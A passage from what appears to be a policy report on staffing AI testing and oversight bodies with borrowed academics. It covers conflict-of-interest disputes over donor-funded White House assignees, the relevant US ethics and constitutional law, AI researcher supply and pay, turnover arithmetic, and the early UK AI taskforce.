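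Divestment means selling the asset that creates the conflict. An official can sell shares in a company, but a consultant cannot sell a tie that comes from past fees and the prospect of future ones. The nearest equivalent is to end current contracts and limit what the person may do after leaving. According to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU bodies, staff must report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the job if it relates to their last three years of work and conflicts with the institution's interests.

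Régibeau's departure shows how much an economist's next job depends on the individual. In April 2023 Politico reported that he was in talks with Compass Lexecon, a consultancy that was working for Apple and Google in open Commission cases. Campaign groups asked the Commission to forbid the move. He replied that he had put off formal discussions until after his term and did not intend to do competition consulting for anyone, according to the Balanced Economy Project's *Civil society letter on Chief Competition Economist*. Another consultancy, Analysis Group, now lists competition policy among his areas of expertise in its online profile, *Pierre Régibeau*. Such work need not break any rule, because the restriction on it expires. Röller, by contrast, had left to run a business school in Berlin, according to *Nieuwe chef-econoom DG Mededinging* (2006), a notice of Neven's appointment. The Commission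 could impose a longer ban, but professors who rely on consulting income might then refuse a three-year post.

Choosing experts without industry ties avoids these problems but leaves fewer candidates. The Commission received only 11 applications, four of them eligible, even after opening the post to applicants worldwide. Experts without clients may also have strong opinions about the industry. Scientific American's *From gadfly to bureaucrat* welcomed Felten to the FTC as a critic who had won an award for his work on digital privacy, and a company under investigation could have called him biased. But criticism based on published research is easier to check than a private consulting relationship, and Felten did not need a company's money to study its products.

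Economists have more trouble working without company clients because the data they need often belongs to companies. Regulators can supply it, as the CFTC did for its visiting economists. An authority that gives young researchers access to such data could train experts who have never needed a company as a client, but it would have to start years before it needed a chief economist.

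## White House assignments paid for by outside funders

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the US president on science and technology. Its temporary staff have worked on the government's AI strategy, though the office does not test AI models or regulate companies. Some of these staff drew salaries from outside organizations, and the dispute was about who paid officials while they were serving. Fiona Scott Morton's critics, by contrast, objected to companies that had paid her before she was due to take office.

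### A small budget and a long staff list

Congress pays for only part of OSTP's staff. The House Science Committee (2026) explains in a hearing charter that the full-time-equivalent figure in OSTP's budget counts only staff whom Congress has authorized it to pay from its appropriation. OSTP reported 46 full-time equivalents for fiscal 2023, up from 22 a year earlier. But a staff list from October 2022 had 136 names, according to Cui and colleagues. Although some of those people may have been part-time, that cannot explain a gap of 90. Other agencies, universities, nonprofits and fellowship programs must have been supporting most of the staff.

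OSTP relied on temporary staff long before the Biden administration. In 2012 it had 93 people, including 20 career employees and ten IPA assignees. In 2020, under President Trump, it had 71, including four political appointees and 21 career staff. The other 46 consisted of 34 people on loan (mostly from federal agencies), five fellows, three consultants and four IPA assignees.

The Biden administration used the IPA more heavily. A list OSTP released under freedom of information law shows 32 assignments between January 21, 2021 and August 12, 2022. Eighteen assignees came from organizations other than universities and colleges, including three from federally funded research centers and one from RAND, a policy research organization. The 2020 figure is a count at one time and the later one covers nineteen months, so the increase was probably smaller than the difference between the two figures.

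Cui and colleagues suspect that OSTP relied on temporary staff because its budget was tight and it wanted people with new ideas. Some assignees held senior posts. Lynne Parker, for example, led the national AI initiative under an IPA agreement, recommended ways to strengthen American AI research, and contributed to the government's strategic plan for that research. But OSTP's roughly 20 career employees cannot easily retain the knowledge of dozens of departing temporary staff. In a 2023 briefing for Congress, *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, Blevins listed staffing practices and possible conflicts of interest among the issues that legislators might want to examine.

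### Eric Schmidt and the Day One fellows

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, invests in AI companies and chaired a federal commission on AI and national security. He also funds Schmidt Futures, which calls itself philanthropic but is a limited liability company, so it could not lend staff under the IPA. It instead gave money to the Day One Project of the Federation of American Scientists, the nonprofit that wrote the primer for agencies on working with academics. The project placed fellows in federal agencies through the IPA and other hiring routes.

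In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid two OSTP officials, including Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Grassley (2023), a letter to OSTP from the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, describes an internal email from August 2021 in which a White House official wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff. After six weeks as a Day One fellow at OSTP, Aidinoff became its acting chief of staff and his fellowship ended.

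*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reports that some of OSTP's own lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt Futures. Rachel Wallace, then OSTP's general counsel, later filed a whistleblower complaint about the potential conflicts, according to *Working the Refs*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, which is critical of the technology industry. Her complaint is only an allegation, but she knew the office from inside and was responsible for its legal advice.

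The Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 fellows whom the Federation of American Scientists had placed in government. They worked in the White House budget office and several departments, including the Department of Energy, which had at least six. Politico reported a similar total in December 2022 and found that White House officials sometimes treated the federation and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable.

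The critics mainly argued that the fellows worked in fields where Schmidt had money at stake. Winters listed Schmidt's holdings in Abacus.AI, in the quantum and AI company Sandbox AQ, and in Rebellion Defense, which develops AI for the military. The Tech Transparency Project pointed to a fellow who worked on immigration and AI at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which appeared to have contracts with Rebellion Defense. The project also found that one fellow worked at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, while on the staff of Schmidt Futures.

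Schmidt Futures replied in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) that it was one of 20 contributors to the fund, that a neutral party distributed the money, and that it had no control over appointments or policies. It added that the government had used pooled charitable money to pay for staff for more than 25 years, and that OSTP kept full discretion over hiring. A White House spokesperson also denied that Schmidt or the federation had any influence over policy, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political donors and advocacy groups.

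The number of contributors is little evidence of how much each one gave. The Tech Transparency Project found that the federation's 2021 annual report listed Schmidt Futures first among its funders, and that a magazine article credited Schmidt Futures with leading the effort to create the Day One Project. Schmidt Futures was therefore probably more important to the fellowships than its statement implied. But neither the Tech Transparency Project nor Winters identified a decision a fellow made in Schmidt's favor. Schmidt had invested in so many fields that almost any technology expert in government would have worked on something that affected him.

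In January 2023 Grassley asked OSTP for records that could have been used to test the critics' argument. He requested a list of every IPA assignee and their duties, the written agreements, OSTP's communications with the federation and Schmidt Futures, and an account of how it checked for conflicts. He sent similar requests to ten agencies in all, according to Federal News Network. Cui and colleagues shared his concern about secrecy, writing in 2024 that the public still learned about assignees mainly from scattered news stories and occasional freedom of information requests.

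### The Georgetown assignee and chip exports

A later dispute concerned Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies AI and national security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites freedom of information documents showing that Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, on an IPA assignment to help with AI policy.

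Almost all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. At about the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration, Moskovitz was also a major investor in the first funding round of Anthropic, a frontier AI vendor. Buchanan then helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls.

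Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies in 2024 about "reasonable concerns that these influential AI fellows are shaping federal policy" for the benefit of their organizations' funders, and he named Moskovitz. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethical rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Biden and Trump had both used the IPA to hire AI experts.

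Buchanan's assignment was funded differently from the Schmidt case. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government repaid it every month, so the documents do not show a donor paying for his work at the White House. A looser tie remains, because his home institution depended on a foundation whose main donor owned part of an AI company.

The evidence that this tie affected policy is weak. Anthropic supported export controls in 2025, but that was years after Buchanan's assignment began, and it does not show that anyone had asked him for them. The Washington Examiner itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. Such donors may still influence policy by deciding which researchers can build careers and become available when an administration needs advisers. The individual agreements Grassley requested would not reveal that kind of influence. In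 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

### Which conflicts the law covers

Four sections of the federal criminal code apply to an IPA assignee's outside ties.

| Section | What it forbids | What it means for an assignee |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | Taking pay for representing someone else in a matter in which the government is a party or has a direct interest | A professor may not take a fee for pressing the university's claim with an agency |
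| 205 | Acting as someone else's agent or attorney in such a matter, even without pay | The professor may not speak for the university in a dispute with the government |
| 208 | Taking a substantial personal part in a particular matter in which the official or the official's employer has a financial interest | The professor must stay out of a decision on a contract with the university unless the agency grants a waiver |
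| 209 | Taking a salary for government work from anyone except the government | The university may still pay the professor, because the IPA allows it |

Section 209 bars outside parties from paying federal officials for their government work. The government's ethics office has concluded that sharing an assignee's cost does not violate this rule, because Congress specifically provided for it in the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The exception depends on who employs the assignee, regardless of where that employer gets its money, so a company that could not legally pay an official directly can give to a nonprofit that does.

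Section 208 is the main reason for recusal, and it is straightforward to apply when the home institution itself would gain. In the 1990s, a Defense Department manager on assignment from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory directed $40.8 million of purchases, about $11 million of which went to the laboratory. The department's inspector general objected that the manager's office had sought a waiver only after the manager started work. In another case, an assignee led a policy office at the housing department from 2011 to 2014 while serving as deputy director of an industry group whose members the office helped regulate. That department's inspector general called this an inherent conflict of interest.

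The section covers only "particular matters," meaning those that focus on specific people or an identifiable class of people. Advice on broad national policy generally falls outside it. Full-time assignees on leave from a university get a further exemption, which lets them work on general rules that affect their university along with many others, such as rules for all federal research grants. Part-time assignees do not get this exemption, because they are not on leave. Neither do assignees from nonprofits and research centers, who made up more than half of those on OSTP's list.

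These rules cover donors less directly. For example, a professor's university might depend on a foundation whose main donor owns shares in an AI company, while the professor's agency is about to evaluate that company's model. Section 208 covers the university's financial interest but not, in itself, the donor's. Under federal ethics standards, officials should also consider whether a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, so an ethics officer could advise the professor to stand aside. That advice depends on the officer's judgment and on the officer knowing about the donor.

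Federal employees can violate Section 208 even when their outside interest and the public interest are the same. In 1993 the Justice Department considered the case of a government researcher who had licensed foreign rights in her invention to a company that was developing it with the government. Everyone wanted the invention to succeed, but the department concluded that she could not work on the project because the license gave her a financial interest.

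Financial disclosure rules depend on the post. Senior assignees may have to publish their finances, but the ethics office has advised that people on loan with a set of one-off duties usually need not file the public form. An assignee can therefore influence AI policy without holding a post that requires public disclosure.

### Constitutional limits on an assignee's authority

Under the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, the president nominates the most senior officers, called principal officers, and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the president, the courts or the heads of departments appoint inferior officers. In Lucia v. SEC (2018), a case about judges inside the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Supreme Court identified officers by whether they hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority.

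Cui and colleagues think most IPA assignees are not officers, because the agreement creates the job, which ends when the agreement does. The risk mainly concerns assignees who fill standing posts. The IPA lets the head of an agency arrange an assignment, but regulations let the head delegate the choice. At the US Geological Survey, part of the Interior Department, office chiefs can approve an agreement. If an assignee approved at that level turned out to be an inferior officer, the approval would almost certainly raise a constitutional problem. The SEC stopped delegating the final choice of its judges after the Lucia ruling.

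A company might have grounds to challenge a visiting scientist's appointment in court if the scientist could order it to withdraw an AI model. A scientist who only tests models and reports the results probably has too little authority to raise this issue.

A White House budget office rule raises a separate doubt. It allows only government employees to perform "inherently governmental" functions, such as setting an agency's policy or choosing who receives its grants. Officials apply the rule mainly to contractors. Cui and colleagues argue that it should not apply to assignees, because they are subject to government ethics laws and do not profit by selling services to the agency. In the 1990s, the Defense Department's inspector general took the stricter view that it does apply to them. The health department bars assignees on loan from performing these functions but has no similar ban for those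 with a temporary federal appointment.

Under the Appropriations Clause, agencies may spend federal money only if Congress has appropriated it. In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding was unconstitutional because it came from outside the annual appropriations process. While the Supreme Court was considering the case, Cui and colleagues warned that similar reasoning might threaten assignees whose pay comes entirely from their home institutions. The Court upheld the bureau's funding in May 2024, which removed the immediate threat. The ruling concerned public money rather than private salaries, but Congress has explicitly allowed home institutions to pay assignees.

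### Proposals for reform

Cui and colleagues want department heads to approve assignments to continuing posts with real authority. They would exempt data scientists and other specialists, because sending every agreement to the department head would remove the IPA's main advantage, its speed. The Supreme Court strengthened the case for their advice in June 2025, when it upheld the appointments of the volunteer experts who decide which preventive care insurers must cover. The health secretary, a department head, appoints and supervises those experts.

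They also want OPM to publish the number of assignees each year and the average share of the cost that agencies pay. For senior assignees, OPM would also publish the name, position, home institution and pay arrangement. OPM resisted a 2022 recommendation to collect fuller data, saying this would burden agencies and discourage them from using the program.

Annual reports would have helped Grassley, but would not have settled either AI dispute. They would have listed the Federation of American Scientists or Georgetown as the home institution without naming Schmidt or Moskovitz. To cover the Schmidt fellows, an agency would also have to name anyone who gave money for a particular post. To cover the Georgetown case, it would need to disclose more, such as the home institution's largest donors and their main AI investments. Universities might resist that, but an agency that judges AI companies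 has a stronger reason to ask for this information than one that studies tax data.

Some agencies wrongly believe that assignees may have no dealings with their home institutions, which in practice rules out part-time work. Cui and colleagues suggest that OPM and the ethics office correct this with a joint regulation, although they worry that a badly written rule could disrupt arrangements that work well. They would also let the GSA match experts to agencies' projects once or twice a year, which would give agencies a public alternative to intermediaries that depend on donors.

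Winters and Schmidt Futures disagreed about Schmidt's influence, but both thought the government was spending too little. Winters wanted Congress to pay for more AI oversight so that agencies would not depend on outside groups with conflicts of interest. Schmidt Futures defended its contributions partly by saying that OSTP was chronically underfunded. Congress could make donor-funded posts less attractive by paying for more of OSTP's staff itself, or by giving OSTP enough money to repay home institutions in full.

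### From borrowed team to permanent office

The Obama administration's Social and Behavioral Sciences Team, often called the "nudge unit," also started with outsiders. It applied research on how people make decisions to government programs. According to Cui and colleagues, all of its original staff were on IPA agreements, which let the administration start work before it could get money from Congress. The New Yorker described the early team as having no budget, mandate or real employees.

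After the assignees showed what such a team could do, the government set up a permanent home for the work in 2015, the Office of Evaluation Sciences at the GSA. The White House team did not continue under the first Trump administration, but the office did. It kept bringing in academics on IPA assignments, timed to fit the university calendar, and lent their skills to other agencies. It also began giving advice on the IPA itself and wrote a guide for agencies in 2022. Demand for its work grew after a 2018 law required agencies to plan evaluations of their programs without giving them extra money for it.

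This was easier than building a permanent AI policy staff at OSTP for several reasons. The behavioral scientists worked on defined projects, usually testing changes to the government's own programs, so few companies had a direct stake in the results. The GSA also repaid universities for senior academics, which avoided questions about a donor's influence over a particular post. Most importantly, the assignees could hand their work to an office whose staff stayed when they left. An official at another agency told Cui and colleagues about a similar plan to bring in assignees one at a time, show their value, and then ask personnel managers to approve a formal team.

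The Office of Evaluation Sciences indirectly drew Congress's attention to the use of the program by its parent agency, the GSA. Grassley sent the GSA one of his 2023 letters, though his concern was the Federation of American Scientists. Cui and colleagues described the office as active in 2024. In March 2025 the GSA closed 18F, its in-house software team, during the Trump administration's staff cuts. It is unclear whether the Office of Evaluation Sciences survived the cuts.

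## Supply, pay, industry ties and retention of AI academics

The White House and earlier agencies could count on universities having suitable people to lend. In AI, companies compete for the same people and hire most of them as soon as they finish their doctorates. Universities still employ far more computing researchers than a testing body could need, but security rules, company ties and short stays reduce the number who can do useful work at one.

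### Where new doctorates go

The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of an annual survey of North American university departments, covers 2,093 people who earned computing doctorates in the United States in 2024–25. Departments knew the first jobs of 1,515 of them. Of these, 935 (61.7 percent) joined companies, 488 (32.2 percent) stayed in academia and 44 (2.9 percent) went into government.

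Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, tracks AI doctorates separately and reports similar figures for the United States and Canada combined. In *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), industry took 62.75 percent of new AI doctorates in 2024, academia 31.59 percent and government less than 5 percent. The number of new AI doctorates rose 22 percent between 2022 and 2024. Stanford HAI adds that industry's share stayed flat and that all of the growth went to academia. These two claims cannot both be exactly right, because a flat share of a larger total means that companies hired more people too. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that 70 percent of people with AI-relevant doctorates took private-sector jobs in 2023.

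Industry's share of new computing PhDs has fluctuated in recent years. Among 63 departments that answered the Computing Research Association's survey every year, it fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 percent in 2025. Government's share is very small, and an increase of two percentage points would give agencies about 30 more people with computing doctorates a year. That is more than the whole staff of the US testing center when the Institute for Law & AI studied it.

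However, many new graduates cannot do the most sensitive work. The Institute for Law & AI notes that crisis response will often require security clearances, which only US citizens can obtain. Nonresidents earned 50.4 percent of the computer science doctorates in the 2025 survey. Departments identified 28 percent of the graduates as US residents, some of whom may be noncitizens, and did not know the status of the rest.

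The supply may also shrink. The 63 departments awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, about 50 percent more than in 2020, but they enrolled 15 percent fewer new doctoral students than a year earlier. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* therefore projects fewer doctorates in the early 2030s. Employer demand is harder to measure. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) found mostly indirect evidence of it, such as changes in salaries and how often universities fill their vacancies.

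### Professors who leave and professors who never arrive

Academic staffing arrangements mostly draw on established faculty, whose numbers have started to fall. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that departments had 6.6 percent fewer assistant professors, 1.1 percent fewer associate professors and 5.4 percent fewer full professors in 2025 than in 2024. This was the first year since at least 2020 in which all three ranks shrank.

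Of the departures that departments reported, only 7.5 percent were directly to industry, while 39 percent were retirements and 38 percent were moves to other universities. Universities seem to have more trouble recruiting people than keeping them. About a quarter of the tenure-track posts they tried to fill in 2025 stayed empty, and posts of any kind most often went unfilled because candidates turned down offers. The survey does not show whether those candidates chose companies or other universities.

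These figures cover all of computing, and AI professors may leave for companies more often than other computing professors. The figures also leave out professors who take leave to work for a company or work there part-time. A department with vacancies has more reason to refuse an agency's request to borrow someone for two years.

### How many academics have company ties

There seems to be no reliable count of AI professors who also work for AI companies. The nearest figures come from studies of published papers. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which examines research on how computers process human language, cites an earlier study by Hottenrott and colleagues of authors across many disciplines. In that study, from under 3 percent to 4.6 percent of authors with more than one affiliation listed both a university and a company. The share in AI is probably well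 above that range, since companies do so much of the research. The 2025 paper treats any academic with a company affiliation as having a conflict of interest.

More academics receive company funding than hold company posts. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that 11 percent of papers at top AI conferences acknowledged industry funding in 2020 and 9 percent did in 2022. The fall does not necessarily mean that companies had less influence, because they had begun to publish major results outside conferences. OpenAI and Meta, for example, released their GPT-4 and LLaMA technical reports themselves.

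The share of funded papers doesn't give the share of funded professors, because one professor may write many papers and a grant that paid for a student's earlier work may not appear in a later paper. The same study notes that support for AI research goes beyond money. Companies can give academics free computing credits or early access to a model, and nobody appears to have counted how many academics receive them. An agency should ask candidates about this support as well as funding, because a professor whose laboratory runs on a vendor's free credits depends on that vendor even without receiving money.

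Papers funded by large technology companies also receive more citations than other papers. The best-known AI academics, whom agencies are most likely to approach, may therefore be more likely than average to have company ties.

Social media research is a useful comparison because it also studies a few large companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that a small number of academics had most of the industry funding and collaboration. If AI is similar, agencies could find many qualified people without such ties, but they could not rely on published disclosures to identify them. Academics with ten years of industry ties disclosed them in about 58 percent of their papers. That was roughly six percentage points higher than the rate for academics with one year of ties, a difference that could be due to chance.

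### Access to models, and skills companies lack

Companies now make more than 90 percent of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI. The most capable models are also the least transparent, because their developers increasingly withhold the training code, data set size and number of parameters. The computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than any university budget. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the US government at one point allocated $1.5 billion to non-defense academic research on AI, while Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. The paper argues that companies also have far more data, partly because they take copyright risks that a university would not.

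Academics can use commercial AI products, but they usually cannot test a model before release, remove its safeguards or look at its internal records. A government testing body can sometimes get this access from a vendor, so it can offer a professor something that no university can. Similarly, the CFTC attracted economists with trading records that nobody outside the commission could see. As at the CFTC, this creates a difficulty, because a professor whose career depends on publishing will want to write about what the tests found. Access also does not make up for a lack of experience with models this large.

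Universities still have an advantage in measurement. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so a small improvement on such a test means little. Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a model's help, need even more careful planning. If 20 percent of people can complete a dangerous task using internet search, a study that tests whether a model raises this to 40 percent needs about 80 people in each group by the usual statistical standards. Medical researchers and psychologists routinely make such calculations, and they know how to recruit comparable groups and deal with people who drop out.

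An experienced university virologist can also tell whether a model's answer would help someone in a laboratory or only sounds as if it would. Academics may look at problems that companies neglect. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that corporate safety research concentrates on work before release, such as alignment and testing, and pays less attention to problems in use, such as bias. Companies therefore do a great deal of pre-release testing, and academics are unlikely to match them in quantity. Academics are more useful for checking whether a test supports the conclusion a company draws from it.

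### Pay

American universities normally pay professors for nine months of the year. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* reports median nine-month salaries for 2025 of $131,032 for assistant professors of computing, $149,014 for associate professors and $203,943 for full professors. These figures cover computing as a whole, and AI professors may earn more. At the same monthly rate, a full professor would earn about $272,000 over twelve months and an assistant professor about $175,000.

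Government pay is close to the lower of those annual figures. The pay cap for federal expert appointments was about $163,000 in 2025, before local supplements. The US Tech Force, a federal program for technologists, offers up to about $200,000, according to ClearanceJobs' *200k Salaries and National Impact* (2026).

Company pay varies too much for an average to be informative. *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* (Ngo, 2026) reports a projected average of $121,667 for new computer science doctorates, from a survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers. That is 4.2 percent less than a year earlier, after a 9.2 percent fall the year before. But Fortune describes AI companies competing for the strongest candidates with very large pay packages. Frontier AI vendors often pay partly in shares or stock options, whose value outsiders cannot easily estimate,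 so there is no dependable public average for their researchers. The Institute for Law & AI judged that employing hundreds of AI security specialists at competitive salaries would be "prohibitively expensive" for the federal government.

| Post | Pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researcher in computing | $66,504 | Median for nine months, 2025 |
| Assistant professor of computing | $131,032 | Median for nine months, 2025 |
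| Full professor of computing | $203,943 | Median for nine months, 2025 |
| Federal expert appointee | About $163,000 | Annual cap in 2025, before local supplements |
| US Tech Force fellow | Up to about $200,000 | Annual salary |
| New computer science doctorate, all employers | $121,667 | Projected average for 2026 |
| Researcher at a frontier AI vendor | Often much higher | No dependable average; may include shares |

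Academic staffing arrangements let professors keep their university salaries, which mainly helps agencies recruit senior people. A full professor might otherwise lose $70,000 or more a year by moving to a government salary. An assistant professor gains little, because the government would pay about the same. A postdoctoral researcher would usually be better off as a direct hire than on loan at a university salary.

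Lending professors to the government for a year or two does not narrow the gap between university and company pay for a researcher choosing between a professorship and a job at a vendor. The gap may widen during an assignment if the professor has to give up consulting, and NSF stopped compensating its rotators for that loss. Researchers already at a vendor cannot use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. If they join the government by another route, they may have to sell shares or stay out of decisions about their former employer. The Institute for Law & AI notes that few people would want to sell their shares for a short appointment.

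### Who stays in government

Figures on how many fellows stay in government after their terms end are hard to find. In 2026 GSA announced a new class of Presidential Innovation Fellows, technologists who join agencies for fixed terms, and said they would fill critical skills gaps. A new class does not show whether earlier fellows passed on skills to their agencies, though it may show that the program is popular.

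In October 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, a study of 27 former chief AI officers, the officials responsible for AI at federal agencies. It found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. If the same holds for borrowed professors, most will return to universities, but this is uncertain because the group was small and the officers' jobs differed from those of visiting researchers.

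Some people who start in temporary research posts stay in government for a long time. GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief's Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government* profiles Travis Hoppe, who came to the National Institutes of Health as a postdoctoral researcher studying how proteins fold. He moved into data analysis, became the first chief AI officer of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left for a company after 15 years in federal service. Hoppe had other government jobs to move into, whereas OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent posts to IPA assignees.

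Chief AI officers also turned over quickly after President Trump returned to office in 2025. FedScoop reported that NSF's officer left that May, and that the health department had replaced an acting officer chosen while he was a Yale undergraduate. Officers at the departments of Agriculture, Commerce and Veterans Affairs stayed on from the previous administration. All three had another senior technical job, such as chief information officer.

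The wider losses were much larger, with the federal workforce shrinking by about 250,000 people according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, took over the US Digital Service, and the GSA closed 18F. Many AI specialists had joined during a hiring drive that President Biden ordered in October 2023 and were still on probation when the cuts began, which made them easier to dismiss. Being direct hires protected them little better than an assignment would have.

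Nobody knows how many of those recruits left. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found only 160 listings for full-time federal jobs requiring AI expertise from the start of 2025 to its publication in April 2026. Agencies had posted 318 technical job listings mentioning AI skills in 2024 alone. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but agencies were clearly not rushing to replace the people they had lost.

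### The US Tech Force

The administration's answer was the US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that it would mainly recruit early-career technologists for two-year terms, who would report to agency leaders and work with leading technology companies. Working with those companies may help an agency modernize its software, but it would be a problem for an agency that evaluates their products.

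OPM is using a faster hiring route, Schedule A. Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force* by the Institute for Law & AI. The institute doubts that the government will automatically recover the value of such a large investment. In January 2026, Brookings raised the related problem that career staff who dislike a change can wait until the temporary technologists leave.

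In *Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration's Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal Tech Talent*, James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, objected that the administration had spent the past year firing or forcing out thousands of skilled technologists. He said that repairing the damage would take far more than a handful of new hires.

A House bill would help fellows stay longer by giving them a quicker route into permanent jobs (Newhouse, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, November 16, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsor will have to introduce it again. There is no retention rate yet because the first fellows, who applied in early 2026, will not finish their two-year terms until 2028.

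### An illustrative example of turnover

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a testing office has 20 posts. Each newcomer waits 4 months for access to restricted material, takes 3 months to learn the work and spends the last 2 months winding it down. Those 9 months are lost however long the person stays, so the useful share of a stay of *T* months is (*T* − 9) / *T*.

On a 24-month tour, 15 months (62.5 percent) are useful, so the office's 20 staff do the work of 12.5 people, and it has to replace 10 of them a year. If people stay for 72 months, 63 months (87.5 percent) are useful, so the same 20 staff do the work of 17.5 people, and the office replaces about 3 a year.

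Extending tours from two years to four adds 3.75 posts' worth of work, while extending them from four years to six adds only 1.25 more. An IPA assignment can last at most four years, and at that length the office gets the work of 16.25 people.

The example's assumptions about access and vacancies are optimistic. The Institute for Law & AI reports that a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material can take six months to more than a year. With a 12-month wait, a 24-month tour would leave 7 useful months, and 20 people would do the work of fewer than 6. The institute also found that even quick hiring routes take three to six months. If each post stood empty for 4 months between 24-month tours, the office would get the work of about 10.7 people instead of 12.5.

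Overlapping tours fill some of these gaps. Suppose an office has 20 posts, and each newcomer on a 24-month tour arrives 4 months before the predecessor leaves. The predecessor covers the post while the newcomer waits for access, so each post gets 15 useful months out of every 20, and the office gets the work of 15 people. But it now pays 24 people on average, each still useful only 62.5 percent of the time, so the extra work comes from the extra salaries. The newcomer also gets access just as the predecessor leaves, so they never work together on restricted material.

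The office would do better to arrange access before the newcomer arrives, while the university still employs them full-time. This raises the useful time on a 24-month tour to 19 months and gives the office the work of about 15.8 people without extra salaries. A short overlap would then let the newcomer work alongside the person they are replacing. If one month of overlap cut the learning period from 3 months to 2, the office would get the work of about 17.4 people while paying about 21.

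| Arrangement | Useful months per person | Work done, in full posts | People paid, on average | Departures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-month tour | 15 | 12.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 24-month tour, 4-month overlap | 15 | 15 | 24 | 12 |
| 24-month tour, access arranged first | 19 | 15.8 | 20 | 10 |
| 24-month tour, access arranged first, 1-month overlap | 20 | 17.4 | 20.9 | 10.4 |
| 48-month stay | 39 | 16.3 | 20 | 5 |
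| 72-month stay | 63 | 17.5 | 20 | 3.3 |

With early access and a short overlap, two-year tours produce almost as much work as six-year stays. To arrange access early, the government would have to start clearing people before it had jobs for them. The Institute for Law & AI proposes something similar, a reserve of already cleared experts whom the government can call on at short notice. The office would still have to find ten new people every year, and its managers would spend much of their time recruiting.

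The example also counts every useful month equally. People usually get better at a job over several years, which favors long stays. But someone who left research six years ago may know little about the newest models, and NSF borrowed scientists to avoid that problem.

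## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute started in 2023 with a few academics and nonprofit researchers on loan. By 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and relied mainly on hiring, often for fixed terms. Its managers faced the common difficulties with pay, staff ties to companies and short stays, but ministers gave them unusually strong support.

### Eleven weeks in 2023

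The technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the government's new AI taskforce in June 2023. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate in April to join. Hogarth described the team he built over the next eleven weeks in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023).

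Two of its scientists came from universities. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and remained an associate professor there. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research in the weeks before the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit that November. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, co-founders of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, agreed to join on secondment to develop tests of AI's effects on society.

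Other organizations partnered with the taskforce and kept their own staff. One was ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. An advisory board included AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

By Hogarth's count, the team's combined experience in frontier AI research had grown from three years to more than 50. This was only a crude measure of how well the team could test models. But the taskforce had assembled the team in less time than a US agency usually needs to complete the paperwork for one IPA assignment. Gal could also join a new and uncertain organization without giving up his university career.

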